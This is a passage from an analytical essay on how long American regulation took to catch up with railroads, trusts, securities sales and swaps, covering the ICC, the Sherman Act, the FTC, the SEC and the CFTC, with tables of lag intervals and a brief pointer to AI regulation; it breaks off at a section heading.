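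Kolko's argument fits the later laws less well. Kolko's chapter *The Hepburn Act* plays down the drama of the Senate debate. Merrill replies that Kolko overlooked how self-executing orders changed the balance of power, and that this change was why senators fought for months over court review. The commission's behavior after 1910 is also hard to reconcile with capture. In 1911 it refused general rate increases that eastern and western railroads had requested.

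Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, offer an economic explanation based on distrust of courts. They argue that larger firms could afford to defeat lawsuits through better lawyers, delay, political influence over the choice of judges, or bribery. Regulation was harder to defeat, in their account, because it could work with smaller penalties.

In their model, a firm decides whether to pay for a safety precaution. The precaution costs C. The chance of an accident is P₁ without the precaution and P₂ with it, and p is the chance that an inspector notices it is missing. The firm takes the precaution only if it expects to save at least C in fines. In the example below, C is $1,000, P₁ is 10 percent, P₂ is 5 percent and p is 50 percent.

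| System | When the firm pays | Smallest fine that works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An inspector finds the precaution missing | C ÷ p | $2,000 |
| Negligence | An accident happens and the precaution was missing | C ÷ P₁ | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | Any accident happens | C ÷ (P₁ − P₂) | $20,000 |

If the firm can escape any penalty by spending $5,000 on subverting the law, it will do so whenever the fine is larger than that, so only inspection works. If the firm becomes ten times as large, the precaution costs $10,000 and the inspection fine has to be at least $20,000. If subversion still costs $5,000, inspection fails too. Under the model, having no law at all is then best, because enforcing one would only waste money.

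The model fits accidents better than freight rates, but it helps explain the ICC's difficulty. Until 1906 the commission depended on the courts it was supposed to replace. Glaeser and Shleifer anticipate the objection that regulators still depend on courts, and reply that courts are harder to subvert when an organized regulator brings the case than when an individual victim does. The commission's record before 1906 counts against that reply, but it does not show that judges were corrupt, because the 1897 rulings rested on a plausible reading of a vague statute.

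In Glaeser and Shleifer's account, Congress had begun to move power from judges to regulators but had not finished, so the gap was neither planned nor purely accidental. They concede that reform came years, possibly decades, after the growth of firms had made it worthwhile. They suggest it was delayed because too few voters had felt the harm, Civil War loyalties dominated elections, and the magazines that exposed corporate abuses had not yet appeared.

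Congress probably knew in 1887 that it was creating a weak commission, and some railroad men welcomed that. It is much less likely that anyone planned for the weakness to last twenty years, because that depended on later court rulings and a stalemate in Congress.

### Britain started earlier, but with safety

Britain's first intercity railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Parliament passed the Railway Regulation Act in 1840, and the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, set up a railway department. Companies had to notify the department before opening a passenger line and report accidents that injured people, and its inspectors could examine the works. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of a line that an inspector thought dangerous. Britain took about ten years to found a regulator and two more to give it a binding power, compared with 37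 and 23 in the United States.

However, the British department of 1840 dealt mainly with safety, while the American commission of 1887 dealt mainly with prices. Britain acted much more slowly on prices. Parliament put maximum charges into the private acts that authorized each railway, but it passed no general ban on unfair preference between customers until 1854, 24 years after the Liverpool line opened. It left enforcement to an ordinary court, the Court of Common Pleas, where cases were expensive and the judges knew little about the railway business. Few traders used it. In 1873 Parliament transferred the work to a specialized Railway Commission.

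Britain had no federal system to divide authority over a journey, and its judges could not strike down an act of Parliament. Yet it too passed a law against discrimination, relied on ordinary courts to enforce it, and took about two decades to try something else. This makes the American gap look less like the result of one hostile Supreme Court, and gives some support to Glaeser and Shleifer's view that ordinary courts were poorly suited to controlling large railways.

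## A ban without a regulator: the trusts and the Sherman Act

In 1890, three years after it created the Interstate Commerce Commission, Congress passed the Sherman Act, which banned monopolies in interstate trade. The act left enforcement to government lawyers and ordinary judges. Congress did not create a specialized agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), until 1914. Oversight therefore came eight years after the first big trust if the 1890 law counts as oversight, or 32 years after if only a specialized agency does.

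### How nine trustees ran forty companies

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil group controlled at least 90 percent of American oil refining capacity. It had bought rivals in several states and held them through a tangle of companies, partnerships and individual owners. The group's lawyer, Samuel Dodd, found a way to run them as one business without merging them.

Under an agreement of January 1882, the owners of about forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees in return for trust certificates, each of which paid a portion of the combined profits. The trustees now held the votes, so they could choose the companies' directors, and the agreement allowed them to choose themselves. At Standard Oil of Ohio they held 34,993 of the 35,000 shares, and the company's directors held the other seven.

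The arrangement removed the reason to compete. Suppose one refinery could gain $20,000 a year by cutting its prices, but its rival would lose $50,000. An independent owner would make the cut. But if the owners of the two refineries hold equal numbers of trust certificates, they split the combined loss of $30,000. The cut then costs each owner $15,000, and the trustees have good reason to prevent it.

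The agreement stayed secret for six years. A New York Senate committee obtained the text from Rockefeller in February 1888, according to The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's hostile history of the company. The committee learned that the trust's property was worth at least $148 million.

### Why state law could reach only part of the trust

A state controlled a corporation through its charter, the document that allowed the company to exist. The state could cancel the charter if the company broke its terms, but no state had chartered the trust, and the trust signed no contracts. When a US House committee investigated in 1888, the trustees swore that they only held shares and passed on dividends, while each company ran its own business. The committee concluded that the bills then under discussion, which targeted combinations to fix prices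 or limit production, would not cover the trust.

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, found the agreement in a fifty-cent book about trusts. In May 1890 he sued Standard Oil of Ohio for letting outsiders run it. The company replied that its shareholders had signed as individuals, and that the company, as a separate legal person, had agreed to nothing.

In March 1892, the Ohio Supreme Court rejected that defense in *State v. Standard Oil Co*. The judges called the company's separate legal personhood a convenient fiction that owners could not use to hide what they were doing together. They accepted that the trust might have made oil cheaper, but said the law had to be based on what monopolies usually do. However, a five-year time limit protected the company's charter, so the court could only order the Ohio company to leave the trust agreement. It had no authority over companies from other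 states.

The trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust. According to the federal government's later complaint, they then moved their shares in 64 of its 84 companies to the other 20, which the same men controlled. Ohio went back to court in 1897. In 1899 the group reorganized under a holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose amended charter let it control other firms by owning their shares. New Jersey now openly permitted much of what Ohio had forbidden.

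### A short law and its first twenty years

Both major parties promised action against monopolies in their 1888 platforms, as Gordon notes in *Sherman Antitrust Act 26 Stat. 209 (1890)*. Senator John Sherman introduced a bill that year, and two other senators revised it heavily, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sherman Anti-Trust Act*. The bill passed with one vote against it in the Senate and none in the House.

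The National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)* reproduces the text, which fits on a page or two. Section 1 bans any contract, conspiracy or combination, "in the form of trust or otherwise," that is "in restraint of trade" among the states. Section 2 bans monopolizing that trade or trying to. Offenders faced up to a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. Government lawyers could ask a federal court to stop a violation, and anyone injured by one could sue for three times their losses.

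Congress defined neither "restraint of trade" nor "monopolize." American Heritage's *Other Sherman's Legacy* (1990) attributes the lopsided vote to this vagueness. That is plausible, since members could vote against the trusts without saying which businesses had to change.

The Supreme Court soon narrowed the Act. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought four Philadelphia refineries in 1892, which gave it 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (January 1895), eight of the nine justices let it keep them. They reasoned that the Act covered monopolies in interstate trade, and that refining sugar was manufacture, not trade. Richard Olney, the attorney general who had inherited the case, believed that the Act rested on a false economic theory, according to Gordon's *Knight Company, E. C., United States v. 156 U.S. 1 (1895)*.

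Meanwhile, the government used the Act against labor unions. In 1894 it obtained a court order against the leaders of the Pullman railroad strike. The lower court relied on the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court upheld the order on other grounds. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a union's boycott of a Connecticut hat maker was an illegal restraint of trade, and that individual members could be liable for the damage.

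President Theodore Roosevelt's administration revived the use of the Act against big business. In 1902 it sued Northern Securities, a holding company that the banker J. P. Morgan had helped set up in 1901 to control two competing railroads. The Supreme Court upheld the company's dissolution in 1904, so the Act now covered control through shares as well as agreements between separate firms.

### From Standard Oil to the Federal Trade Commission

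In February 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations, which could investigate companies but not give them orders. That month Congress also set aside money for antitrust enforcement for the first time. The FTC (2003) credits the bureau's investigation of the oil industry with helping the government prosecute Standard Oil.

The government sued the Standard Oil group in November 1906, accusing it of taking railroad rebates, cutting prices only where it had rivals, spying on competitors and running fake independent companies. A court-appointed examiner collected evidence for nearly two years, and the record filled 23 volumes. The lower court ruled for the government in 1909 and barred Standard Oil of New Jersey from voting its shares in 37 subsidiaries or controlling them in any other way. The Supreme Court heard the case twice and upheld the order, with changes, on 15 May 1911.

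In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court also said that the Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade, a reading that became known as the rule of reason. In the 1897 *Trans-Missouri* case, the Court had used language that seemed to ban every restraint. Dodd, who designed the trust, had long argued for the narrower reading, but he died in 1907, before the Court adopted it. The Court ruled against Standard Oil even under that reading.

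*A Brief History*, a book chapter on the FTC's origins, recounts that many critics thought the rule of reason would let judges excuse monopolies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The FTC Tacks Into the Gale, Battening No Hatches* links that worry to the 1912 election, in which control of big business was a leading issue. Congress passed two laws in the autumn of 1914. The Clayton Act named practices that could be illegal, such as buying a competitor's shares to reduce competition. It also tried to protect unions, but the Supreme Court read that protection narrowly in 1921. The Federal Trade Commission Act replaced the Bureau of Corporations with a commission that could order firms to stop "unfair methods of competition."

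The new commission started slowly and had fewer functions than it has now. *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency* (Winerman and Kovacic) describes high turnover among its first commissioners, sharp swings in staff numbers, and a virtual suspension of antitrust during the First World War. *The Original FTC* (Nachmany, 2025) cites Justice Scalia's description of it as "the old Federal Trade Commission, before it acquired many of its current functions."

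### The four dates, counted twice

The capability is putting competing companies under one board, and 1882 is the best date for it. Standard Oil had made a similar agreement in 1879, and counting from then would add three years to the lag. The trigger is the 1888 investigations for the Sherman Act and the 1911 ruling for the FTC.

| Date or interval | Sherman Act as founding | FTC as founding |
|---|---|---|
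| Capability date | 1882 | 1882 |
| Trigger date | 1888, trust investigations | May 1911, *Standard Oil* |
| Founding date | July 1890 | September 1914 |
| Effective date | 1904, *Northern Securities* | 1919, first order upheld on appeal |
| Capability to founding | 8 years | 32 years |
| Trigger to founding | 2 years | 3 years |
| Founding to effective | 14 years | 5 years |
| Capability to effective | 22 years | 37 years |

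The effective dates are debatable. The government had already won *Trans-Missouri* in 1897, but that case concerned a rate agreement between separate railroads, not companies under common control. For Standard Oil alone, the date would be 1911, 21 years after the Act and 29 years after the trust was formed. The FTC order of 1919 concerned misleading advertising by the retailer Sears, Roebuck, not trusts.

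The Sherman Act column is the better measure. By the FTC column, the trusts had no working overseer until 1919, eight years after the Supreme Court had broken up the largest of them. This report also dates the founding of oversight from the first national statute or agency, which here is the Act of 1890. But the eight-year lag before the Act makes Congress look faster than it was, because the ban did little to the trusts for the next 14 years.

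### Whether a broad statute saves time

A broad law might shorten later lags because it already covers capabilities its drafters never saw. The holding company, the main replacement for the trust after 1890, is a good test. The words "or otherwise" in Section 1 were broad enough to include it, so Congress did not have to pass a new law between 1901, when Morgan's group formed Northern Securities, and 1904, when the group lost it. A more specific law might well have failed, as the House committee found when it compared the narrower bills of 1888 with the trust agreement. The government was still using the Act a century later, against Microsoft.

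The objection is that a vague law moves the delay from the legislature to the courts. In 1911, 21 years after Congress passed the Act, Chief Justice White wrote that the two sides' views of its meaning were "as wide apart as the poles." In that time the Court had exempted manufacturing, seemed to ban every restraint of trade, extended the Act to holding companies, and then limited it to unreasonable restraints. By 1911 the justices regarded the sugar company's defense as long since rejected. They cited the hat makers' case among other rulings, so a lawsuit against a union had helped bring manufacturers under the Act.

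Vagueness explains only part of the 14 years. The Court decided the sugar case on the division of power between Congress and the states, which would have hampered a detailed statute too. Enforcement also depended on an attorney general who wanted to use the Act, and Olney had little faith in it. Roosevelt's administration sued Northern Securities a year before Congress provided any special funding, which suggests that willingness mattered more than money. An agency would not necessarily have been faster, since the railroad commission took 23 years to become effective.

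On this evidence, a broad statute does little to speed up regulation of the corporate power that prompted it, because the courts have to work out what the statute means. It helps more with powers that companies acquire later. Northern Securities lasted less than three years, while the trust form had gone eight years without any federal law against it.

### Competition before the breakup

Standard Oil was losing ground well before the government sued. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, estimate its share of the country's refining capacity:

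| Year | Standard's share of refining capacity | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 90–95% | Two years before the main trust agreement |
| 1899 | 82% | New Jersey holding company takes over |
| 1906 | 70% | Federal government sues |
| 1911 | 64% | Supreme Court orders the breakup |

Most of the fall came before the suit. The main cause was new oilfields, which gave other firms crude oil that Standard did not control. After 1900 Standard bought only about 10 percent of Gulf Coast oil, and Gulf Oil and the Texas Company grew up there. Its share of fuel oil sales dropped from 85 percent in 1899 to 31 percent in 1906–1911.

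The Supreme Court nevertheless found that the New Jersey company's control over the oil trade had grown since 1899. Both findings can be true because the industry's output of refined products more than doubled between 1899 and 1909, so Standard could lose market share and still become much bigger. It also kept about 75 percent of the market for kerosene, then the main lamp fuel.

Competition had begun to weaken Standard's hold on the market before federal oversight arrived, but it was far from ending it. State antitrust law may also have helped Standard's competitors. Williamson and colleagues list three reasons historians give for Standard's absence from the Gulf Coast: the Texas crude yielded little kerosene, Standard's managers preferred to invest in other fields, and Texas had already brought an antitrust case against Standard's main marketing company in the state.

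## Crisis as the trigger: the 1929 crash and the securities acts

Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, 43 months after the stock market crash of October 1929. Kansas had regulated the same practice in 1911, with a law to protect its residents from people selling worthless shares. Counted from that year, the federal lag was 22 years, 18 of them before the crash.

### Selling securities to the public

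A security is a tradable claim on a company or a government, like a share or a bond. Its value depends on facts that the seller usually knows and the buyer does not, such as whether a mine contains any silver. Americans had traded securities regularly since about 1791, but for a long time most buyers were merchants, banks and the rich. By the early twentieth century, salesmen were also offering shares in mines, oil wells and land schemes to farmers and small savers.

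In 1911 Kansas began requiring anyone who sold securities there to get permission from the state's bank commissioner, who could refuse if the offer looked unfair. Other states passed similar "blue sky laws," probably named for the complaint that promoters would sell shares in the blue sky. The Cato Institute's *Wasting a Crisis*, a short account of a book by the legal scholar Paul Mahoney, dates most of these laws to between 1911 and 1931.

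The securities trade grew much larger in the 1920s. During the First World War the government had sold Liberty Bonds to millions of people who had never owned a security, and banks then set up sales companies to reach the same customers.

By 1933 every state except Nevada had a blue sky law. Goralnik's *Securities as Subjects of Interstate Commerce*, a law student's note written soon after the federal act, explains that sellers avoided these laws by staying out of the buyer's state and doing business by mail. A promoter in New York could mail a brochure to a farmer in Kansas and take the farmer's check without ever entering the Kansas commissioner's jurisdiction. In 1922 Congressman Denison of Illinois introduced a bill to stop people using the mails to sell securities in violation of state law. Congress did not pass it, and passed no other bill on the subject for the next eleven years.

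Goralnik cites a Senate report's estimate that Americans had been cheated out of $25 billion in a decade. The figure probably overstates the fraud, because the report dates from 1933, when Congress was considering the new law and the value of honest securities had also collapsed.

### From the crash to the two acts

The Dow Jones index of leading shares lost almost a quarter of its value on 28 and 29 October 1929. By the summer of 1932 it was almost 90 percent below its peak. The Senate's banking committee began to investigate the stock exchange that year, but the investigation had little effect until January 1933, when the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its counsel.

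In February Pecora questioned Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank. The bank's sales arm, the National City Company, had sold the public $90 million of Peruvian government bonds without mentioning that its own staff had reported that Peru was a bad credit risk. Peru had since defaulted. Mitchell resigned within days. Franklin Roosevelt, who had promised in his campaign to clean up the financial markets, became president on 4 March, and the Securities Act became law on 27 May.

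The Act required companies to register new issues with the Federal Trade Commission and to publish specified facts about their business. Nobody could sell the securities until the registration took effect, and buyers could sue over misleading statements. Unlike the Kansas commissioner, the federal regulator did not judge whether the investment was good.

The Securities Exchange Act followed in June 1934, 55 months after the crash. It covered the trading of securities after their first sale and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also took over registration from the FTC. The exchanges continued to police their own members day to day, but now under the SEC's supervision. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) recommends this arrangement for AI companies.

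*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) describes a financial crisis as a standard example of a focusing event, drawing on political scientist John Kingdon's work on how issues reach the top of the agenda. Heavy press coverage and widespread fear lead voters to demand action. Legislators who want to be re-elected conclude that they must pass something, even though nobody yet fully understands what went wrong.

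The Denison bill supports this account. It proposed federal regulation in 1922, while share prices were rising, and Congress did not enact it. After the crash, Congress passed a stronger law. But the crash was not enough by itself, because Congress passed no securities law during three years of falling prices. The Act came about three months after Mitchell's testimony, once an election had changed the government and the hearings had given the public someone to blame.

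### The SEC in court

The Supreme Court might have struck down the new laws. Congress can regulate trade among the states, but the Court had held in the nineteenth century that an insurance policy was a private contract, not an article of commerce. It had said much the same about promissory notes as late as 1927. Goralnik thought the Court could uphold the Securities Act if it wanted to. One helpful precedent was a 1903 ruling that lottery tickets were articles of commerce.

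The SEC lost its first Supreme Court case in 1936. A seller named Jones had filed a registration statement that the SEC's staff thought inaccurate. When the SEC moved to block the sale and demanded his records, Jones withdrew the statement and refused to hand over the records. Six justices sided with him, reasoning that investors were in no danger once the offer was withdrawn. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* recounts that they compared the agency to the Star Chamber, an English court notorious for its abuses. Justice Cardozo wrote in dissent that "recklessness and deceit do not automatically excuse themselves by notice of repentance."

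A larger fight had already begun in August 1935, when Congress gave the SEC power over the holding companies that controlled much of the country's electricity supply, including the power to break some of them up. Fifty-seven smaller utilities registered as the law required, but more than a hundred companies sued instead, in thirteen federal courts.

The SEC chose the Electric Bond and Share Company as its test case and deliberately moved slowly, hoping that at least one of the four justices most hostile to such laws would retire first. It also asked for a ruling only on the duty to register, not on the power to break up companies. Both choices worked. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Electric Bond and Share Co. v. SEC* in 1938, with only one dissent, two of the four had retired and Roosevelt had replaced them. The SEC Historical Society judges that by 1940 the argument over the agency's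 enforcement powers seemed to have ended.

The Court's new members helped the SEC in another way. Pritchard and Thompson, in *Securities Law and the New Deal Justices*, describe how several of Roosevelt's appointees had already worked on these laws. Stanley Reed and Robert Jackson had defended the utility law's constitutionality in court, and William O. Douglas had chaired the SEC. As justices, they interpreted the securities laws generously.

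### The four dates

The best choice for the capability date is 1911, because Kansas would hardly have passed its law that year unless sales to the public were already hurting people. Someone who counts only the mass selling of the 1920s could start at 1920. The state laws don't count as the founding date because they gave only partial cover. For example, sellers could easily evade them by using the mail.

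The date when oversight became effective is less certain. Most issuers registered from 1933 onwards, which supports an early date. But the SEC lost its first Supreme Court case, and it was so unsure of its position that it postponed its own test case. A date of 1938 is therefore safer, although that year's ruling concerned the utility law, not the acts of 1933 and 1934.

| Date or interval | Securities sold to the public | If another date is used |
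|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 1911 | 1920, mass selling by banks |
| Trigger date | October 1929, crash | February 1933, Mitchell's testimony |
| Founding date | May 1933, Securities Act | June 1934, SEC |
| Effective date | 1938, *Electric Bond and Share* | 1933, first registrations |
| Capability to founding | 22 years | 13 years |
| Trigger to founding | 43 months | 3 months, or 55 months to the SEC |
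| Founding to effective | 5 years | less than 1 year |
| Capability to effective | 27 years | 13 to 22 years |

Five years is much shorter than the railroad commission's 23, probably in part because of how the law was designed. A company could not sell until its registration took effect, so delay hurt the company rather than the regulator, as it had hurt the railroads after 1906. The SEC was also lucky that the Court changed its view of business regulation in general while the utility case was on its way there.

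### Mahoney's challenge

The usual account is that reckless, unregulated markets caused the Depression, and that the two acts then brought them under control by forcing sellers to tell the truth. In *Wasting a Crisis*, Mahoney argues that politicians tell this kind of story after every crash to draw attention away from their own earlier policies.

Mahoney (2015), in *Prepared Statement of Paul G. Mahoney*, told a House committee that companies selling securities before 1933 already published descriptions of their business and financial figures, and that the 1933 Act changed these only modestly. In his view, the Act mainly affected competition among banks. Older firms such as J.P. Morgan bought new issues wholesale, passed them to retail brokers, and told the brokers where, to whom and at what price to sell. In the 1920s newcomers, including the National City Company, sold faster and let brokers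 undercut one another, and by 1928 they had overtaken the three leading wholesale firms.

The Securities Act helped the older firms recover. It barred sales before an official date, which depended on the lead bank's cooperation. The original Act also banned giving out information about an offering before the company filed its registration. These rules stopped retail brokers from taking orders early, which had been the newcomers' advantage. Mahoney estimates that the Act raised the combined market share of the top five investment banks by 12 percent.

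Mahoney also attributes the law's good reputation to the rarity of crashes. Another crash is unlikely to follow soon, whatever Congress does, so almost any law passed after one will seem to have worked.

The Pecora hearings are a problem for this account. The National City Company, one of Mahoney's energetic newcomers, was also the firm that kept quiet about Peru, and its voluntary disclosures left out what buyers most needed to know. Mahoney concedes that sellers before 1933 often failed to reveal conflicts of interest, such as an unusually high commission for the broker recommending a bond. Mahoney calls the Act's rules on these conflicts its most useful part, and agrees that defrauded buyers had trouble suing in distant states. Parliament had added similar disclosure duties to British company law in 1900, 33 years before the Act.

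The Denison bill also shows that demand for a federal law existed seven years before the crash. The Act quite possibly protected both buyers and J.P. Morgan. Mahoney's evidence on competition does not change any of the four dates, but it does affect how much harm the lag did. Buyers before 1933 had state law and some voluntary disclosure, so they had some protection during the 22 years, though it was patchy.

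### How often crashes bring laws

Mahoney agrees with defenders of the Act about its timing, saying that major securities reforms always follow a crash. Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, makes a more careful version of this claim, based on three centuries of English and American history. Speculators took up every faster means of communication as soon as it appeared. In the winter of 1791–92, three express stagecoaches a day ran between New York and Philadelphia, carrying agents who profited from price differences between the cities. Speculators later used the telegraph and the telephone. Crashes led to bursts of new securities law, but none of these inventions did. After a crash in 1792, New York passed a statute the same year.

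Banner's explanation is that the public has always distrusted speculators. People complained in the 1690s, and were still complaining in the 1990s, that trading shares was gambling and drew money away from honest business. The complaint gets nowhere while prices rise, because too many people are making money. When prices fall, much of the opposition to regulation disappears, and some former enthusiasts become critics.

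Banner calls this a general trend, not a rule, and his dates for eighteenth-century England fit that description. He lists six periods of falling prices between 1720 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new regulation, though it didn't necessarily pass any, during or soon after five of them, but he lists no proposal for the 1758–62 decline. His history is better evidence that securities laws mostly follow crashes than that crashes mostly lead to laws, because he doesn't count the later crashes that had no legal consequence.

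For *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Hail, Tahoun and Wang worked with local researchers to search newspapers, legal records and earlier studies in 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, such as accounting fraud and embezzlement, and 1,081 new regulations on financial reporting and investor protection. They then tested whether scandals in one period helped predict regulation in the next, after allowing for earlier regulation, national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries.

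Scandals made new regulation only slightly more likely. A country with no scandal in the previous three years had a 16 percent chance of a new regulation in a given year, compared with 22 percent for a country with a scandal in each of those years.

The pattern was statistically significant for 1946 to 2015 as a whole, but not before 1946 or for 1970 to 2015 alone. The securities acts, the most often cited example of a law following a scandal, therefore fall in a period when the pattern was not significant. To explain the earlier result, Hail and colleagues suggest that fewer governments were elected before the war, so fewer felt public pressure, and that older newspapers are harder to search. The later result is partly due to scandals becoming so common after 1970 that Japan had only eight years without one and Britain six, which leaves few years for comparison. Regulators may also have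 become quicker, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Regulation also came before scandals, so the pattern is more complicated than scandals leading to laws that end them. After three years with new rules, the chance of a scandal in the next year rose from 21 to 35 percent, a bigger difference than scandals made to the chance of new rules. Firms may have moved their misconduct to areas the rules didn't cover, or the rules may have outlawed conduct that people used to tolerate.

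Hail and colleagues left general financial crises out of their definition of a scandal, so they did not test Banner's claim directly. When they added crises as a separate factor, the model explained no more than before. They also found that scandals predicted regulation in emerging markets but not in developed ones, so the result is weaker evidence about how Congress acts.

### Romano's test

Romano's study is closer to the American case, although it covers banking laws and so leaves out the two securities acts. Romano proposes an "iron law": Congress always responds to a financial crisis with legislation that adds to regulation. Romano tests this on 25 statutes passed between 1927 and 2010, chosen from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of important banking laws. The crises are the Great Depression (1929–33), the failure of many savings and loan associations (1984–91) and the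 global financial crisis (2007–10). Romano calls a statute crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten of the 25 qualify, six of them from the savings and loan crisis.

Romano first used a runs test, which checks whether events are scattered randomly through a sequence. Ten coin tosses landing heads followed by ten landing tails, for example, make only two runs, far fewer than chance would normally produce. The crisis-driven statutes were bunched together much more than chance would explain (z = −4.06), while the others were not (z = 0.65).

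This result is weaker than it looks, because a statute counts as crisis-driven only if it falls inside one of three short windows. Crisis-driven statutes would therefore form three clusters even if Congress had passed banking laws at random dates.

Romano's second test avoids the problem by putting all 25 statutes together and asking whether Congress was more likely to pass one in a crisis period. It uses a logit model, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of an event:

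P(statute in a given year) = F(β₀ + β₁ × Crisis)

Crisis is 1 in a crisis period and 0 otherwise, and F turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The estimate of β₁ was 1.35, with a standard error of 0.54 and a p-value of 0.013. Because the model has a single yes-or-no factor, these figures can be converted back into counts. Congress passed at least one important banking law in 10 of the 21 crisis-period years (48 percent) and in 12 of the other 63 (19 percent). The odds of passing one were therefore 10 to 11 in crisis periods and 12 to 51 otherwise, or about 3.9 times as high in crisis periods.

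That is decent evidence that crises speed up banking legislation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.3 to 11. Three crises are also a small sample, however many years they lasted. The studies Romano used to date the crises identified them by government intervention as well as bank distress, so a crisis the government ignored might not have been counted.

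More than half of the years with an important banking law fell outside any crisis period. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) likewise disputes the theory that Congress passes major financial laws only in response to a crisis. Romano agrees that Congress also legislates outside crises but argues that those laws differ. The crisis-driven statutes contained an average of 1,220 restrictive words such as "shall" and "prohibited," compared with 339 in the others. They also had almost three times as many conditional words such as "if" and "unless," Romano's measure of complexity. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a companion paper, finds that the press also paid more attention to banking before crisis-driven laws, as the focusing-event idea predicts.

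### What happens before the crisis

Banner, Hail and colleagues, and Romano all measure the time to a law from a crisis or scandal rather than from the new capability. For the securities acts, the interval they study is the last three and a half years of the 22 between the capability and the law.

The wait before a crisis can vary far more than the wait after it. New York passed its securities law in 1792, only about a year after regular trading began, because the market had crashed almost at once. Though only a state law, it shows how quickly a legislature can act when harm comes early. The buyers of the 1910s and 1920s waited longer, mainly because prices kept recovering until 1929. A capability that harms people steadily, without a crash or a scandal, would be missing from these studies altogether rather than counted as a slow case.

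## Oversight removed, then restored: over-the-counter derivatives

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures markets, asked the public whether privately traded derivatives needed tighter rules. Congress froze the commission's powers over them that October and removed most of those powers in December 2000. Congress restored and enlarged them in 2010, after a crisis in which a large seller of derivatives needed a government rescue. The ten-year gap in oversight was a deliberate choice by Congress, not a delay in responding to a new capability.

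### Swaps, and why nobody could see who owed what

The most common over-the-counter derivative is the swap, in which two parties agree to exchange payments. Suppose a company has a $1 million loan at a market interest rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent a year on $1 million and to receive the market rate. If the market rate rises to 7 percent, the bank owes the company the difference, $20,000 a year, which covers the loan interest above 5 percent. If the rate falls to 3 percent, the company owes the bank $20,000 a year.

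The $1 million is the notional amount. It never changes hands, so adding up notional amounts exaggerates what is at stake. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) cites a survey by a trade group, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, that put the notional value of the main types at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997. The commission estimated their market value at only about $860 billion.

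A credit default swap works more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a bond or loan defaults. An investor with $10 million of mortgage bonds might pay $100,000 a year. If the bonds become worthless, the seller owes $10 million. The contract may also require the seller to hand over collateral when the bonds lose value. If they fell to $7 million, the seller could have to find $3 million immediately, even without a default. Buyers don't have to own the bonds, so ten of them could buy protection on the same $10 million, and the seller could owe $100 million.

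Born (1998) explained to Congress in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that a clearinghouse on a futures exchange stands between buyer and seller and pays if either fails. In a private swap, each party bears that risk. Suppose Bank B has sold $50 million of protection to Bank C and bought the same protection from Bank A. Bank B looks safe because A's payment would cover what B owes C. If A fails, B has to pay the $50 million itself, and C had no way of knowing that its safety depended on A.

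Regulators could not see these chains either. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009.

### An exemption, and a question about it

The first well-known swap dates from 1981, when IBM and the World Bank exchanged payments in different currencies. American law required futures to trade on exchanges that the CFTC supervised, and some swaps closely resembled futures. If a court ruled that those swaps were futures, they would be illegal, and whoever was losing money on them might refuse to pay.

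The CFTC reduced that danger in 1989 by promising to leave individually tailored swaps between businesses alone. In 1992 Congress let the agency grant formal exemptions, and in January 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps between banks, large companies and other sophisticated parties, backdating the exemption to 1974. An exempt swap could not be standardized, trade on an exchange-like system or pass through a clearinghouse. These conditions separated swaps from futures but kept the exempt market private. The CFTC retained its powers against fraud and manipulation, and in December 1994 it ordered an affiliate of the bank Bankers Trust to stop selling swaps fraudulently.

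*Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a chapter by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how swaps then became more standardized as dealers adopted common master agreements, which made it less certain that the exemption covered them. The GAO had also counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a list of questions that included whether dealers should register, hold minimum capital or report their trades. The CFTC proposed no rule and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

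Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt objected the same day. In *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin* (1998), they expressed "grave concerns," questioned the CFTC's authority over swaps and offered to seek legislation. Notes from a regulators' meeting the month before, published in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, record a worry that the market could move to London.

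The concern about legal doubt had some basis, because the validity of trillions of dollars of contracts depended on the exemption. But Born testified in July that CFTC staff had looked for signs of market disruption and found none. She also reminded Congress of a 1994 letter in which the heads of the same four agencies accepted that the CFTC could add conditions to the exemption when needed. Greenspan had conceded on the day of the release that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was "until we have it really tested."

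### A near-disaster that brought less regulation

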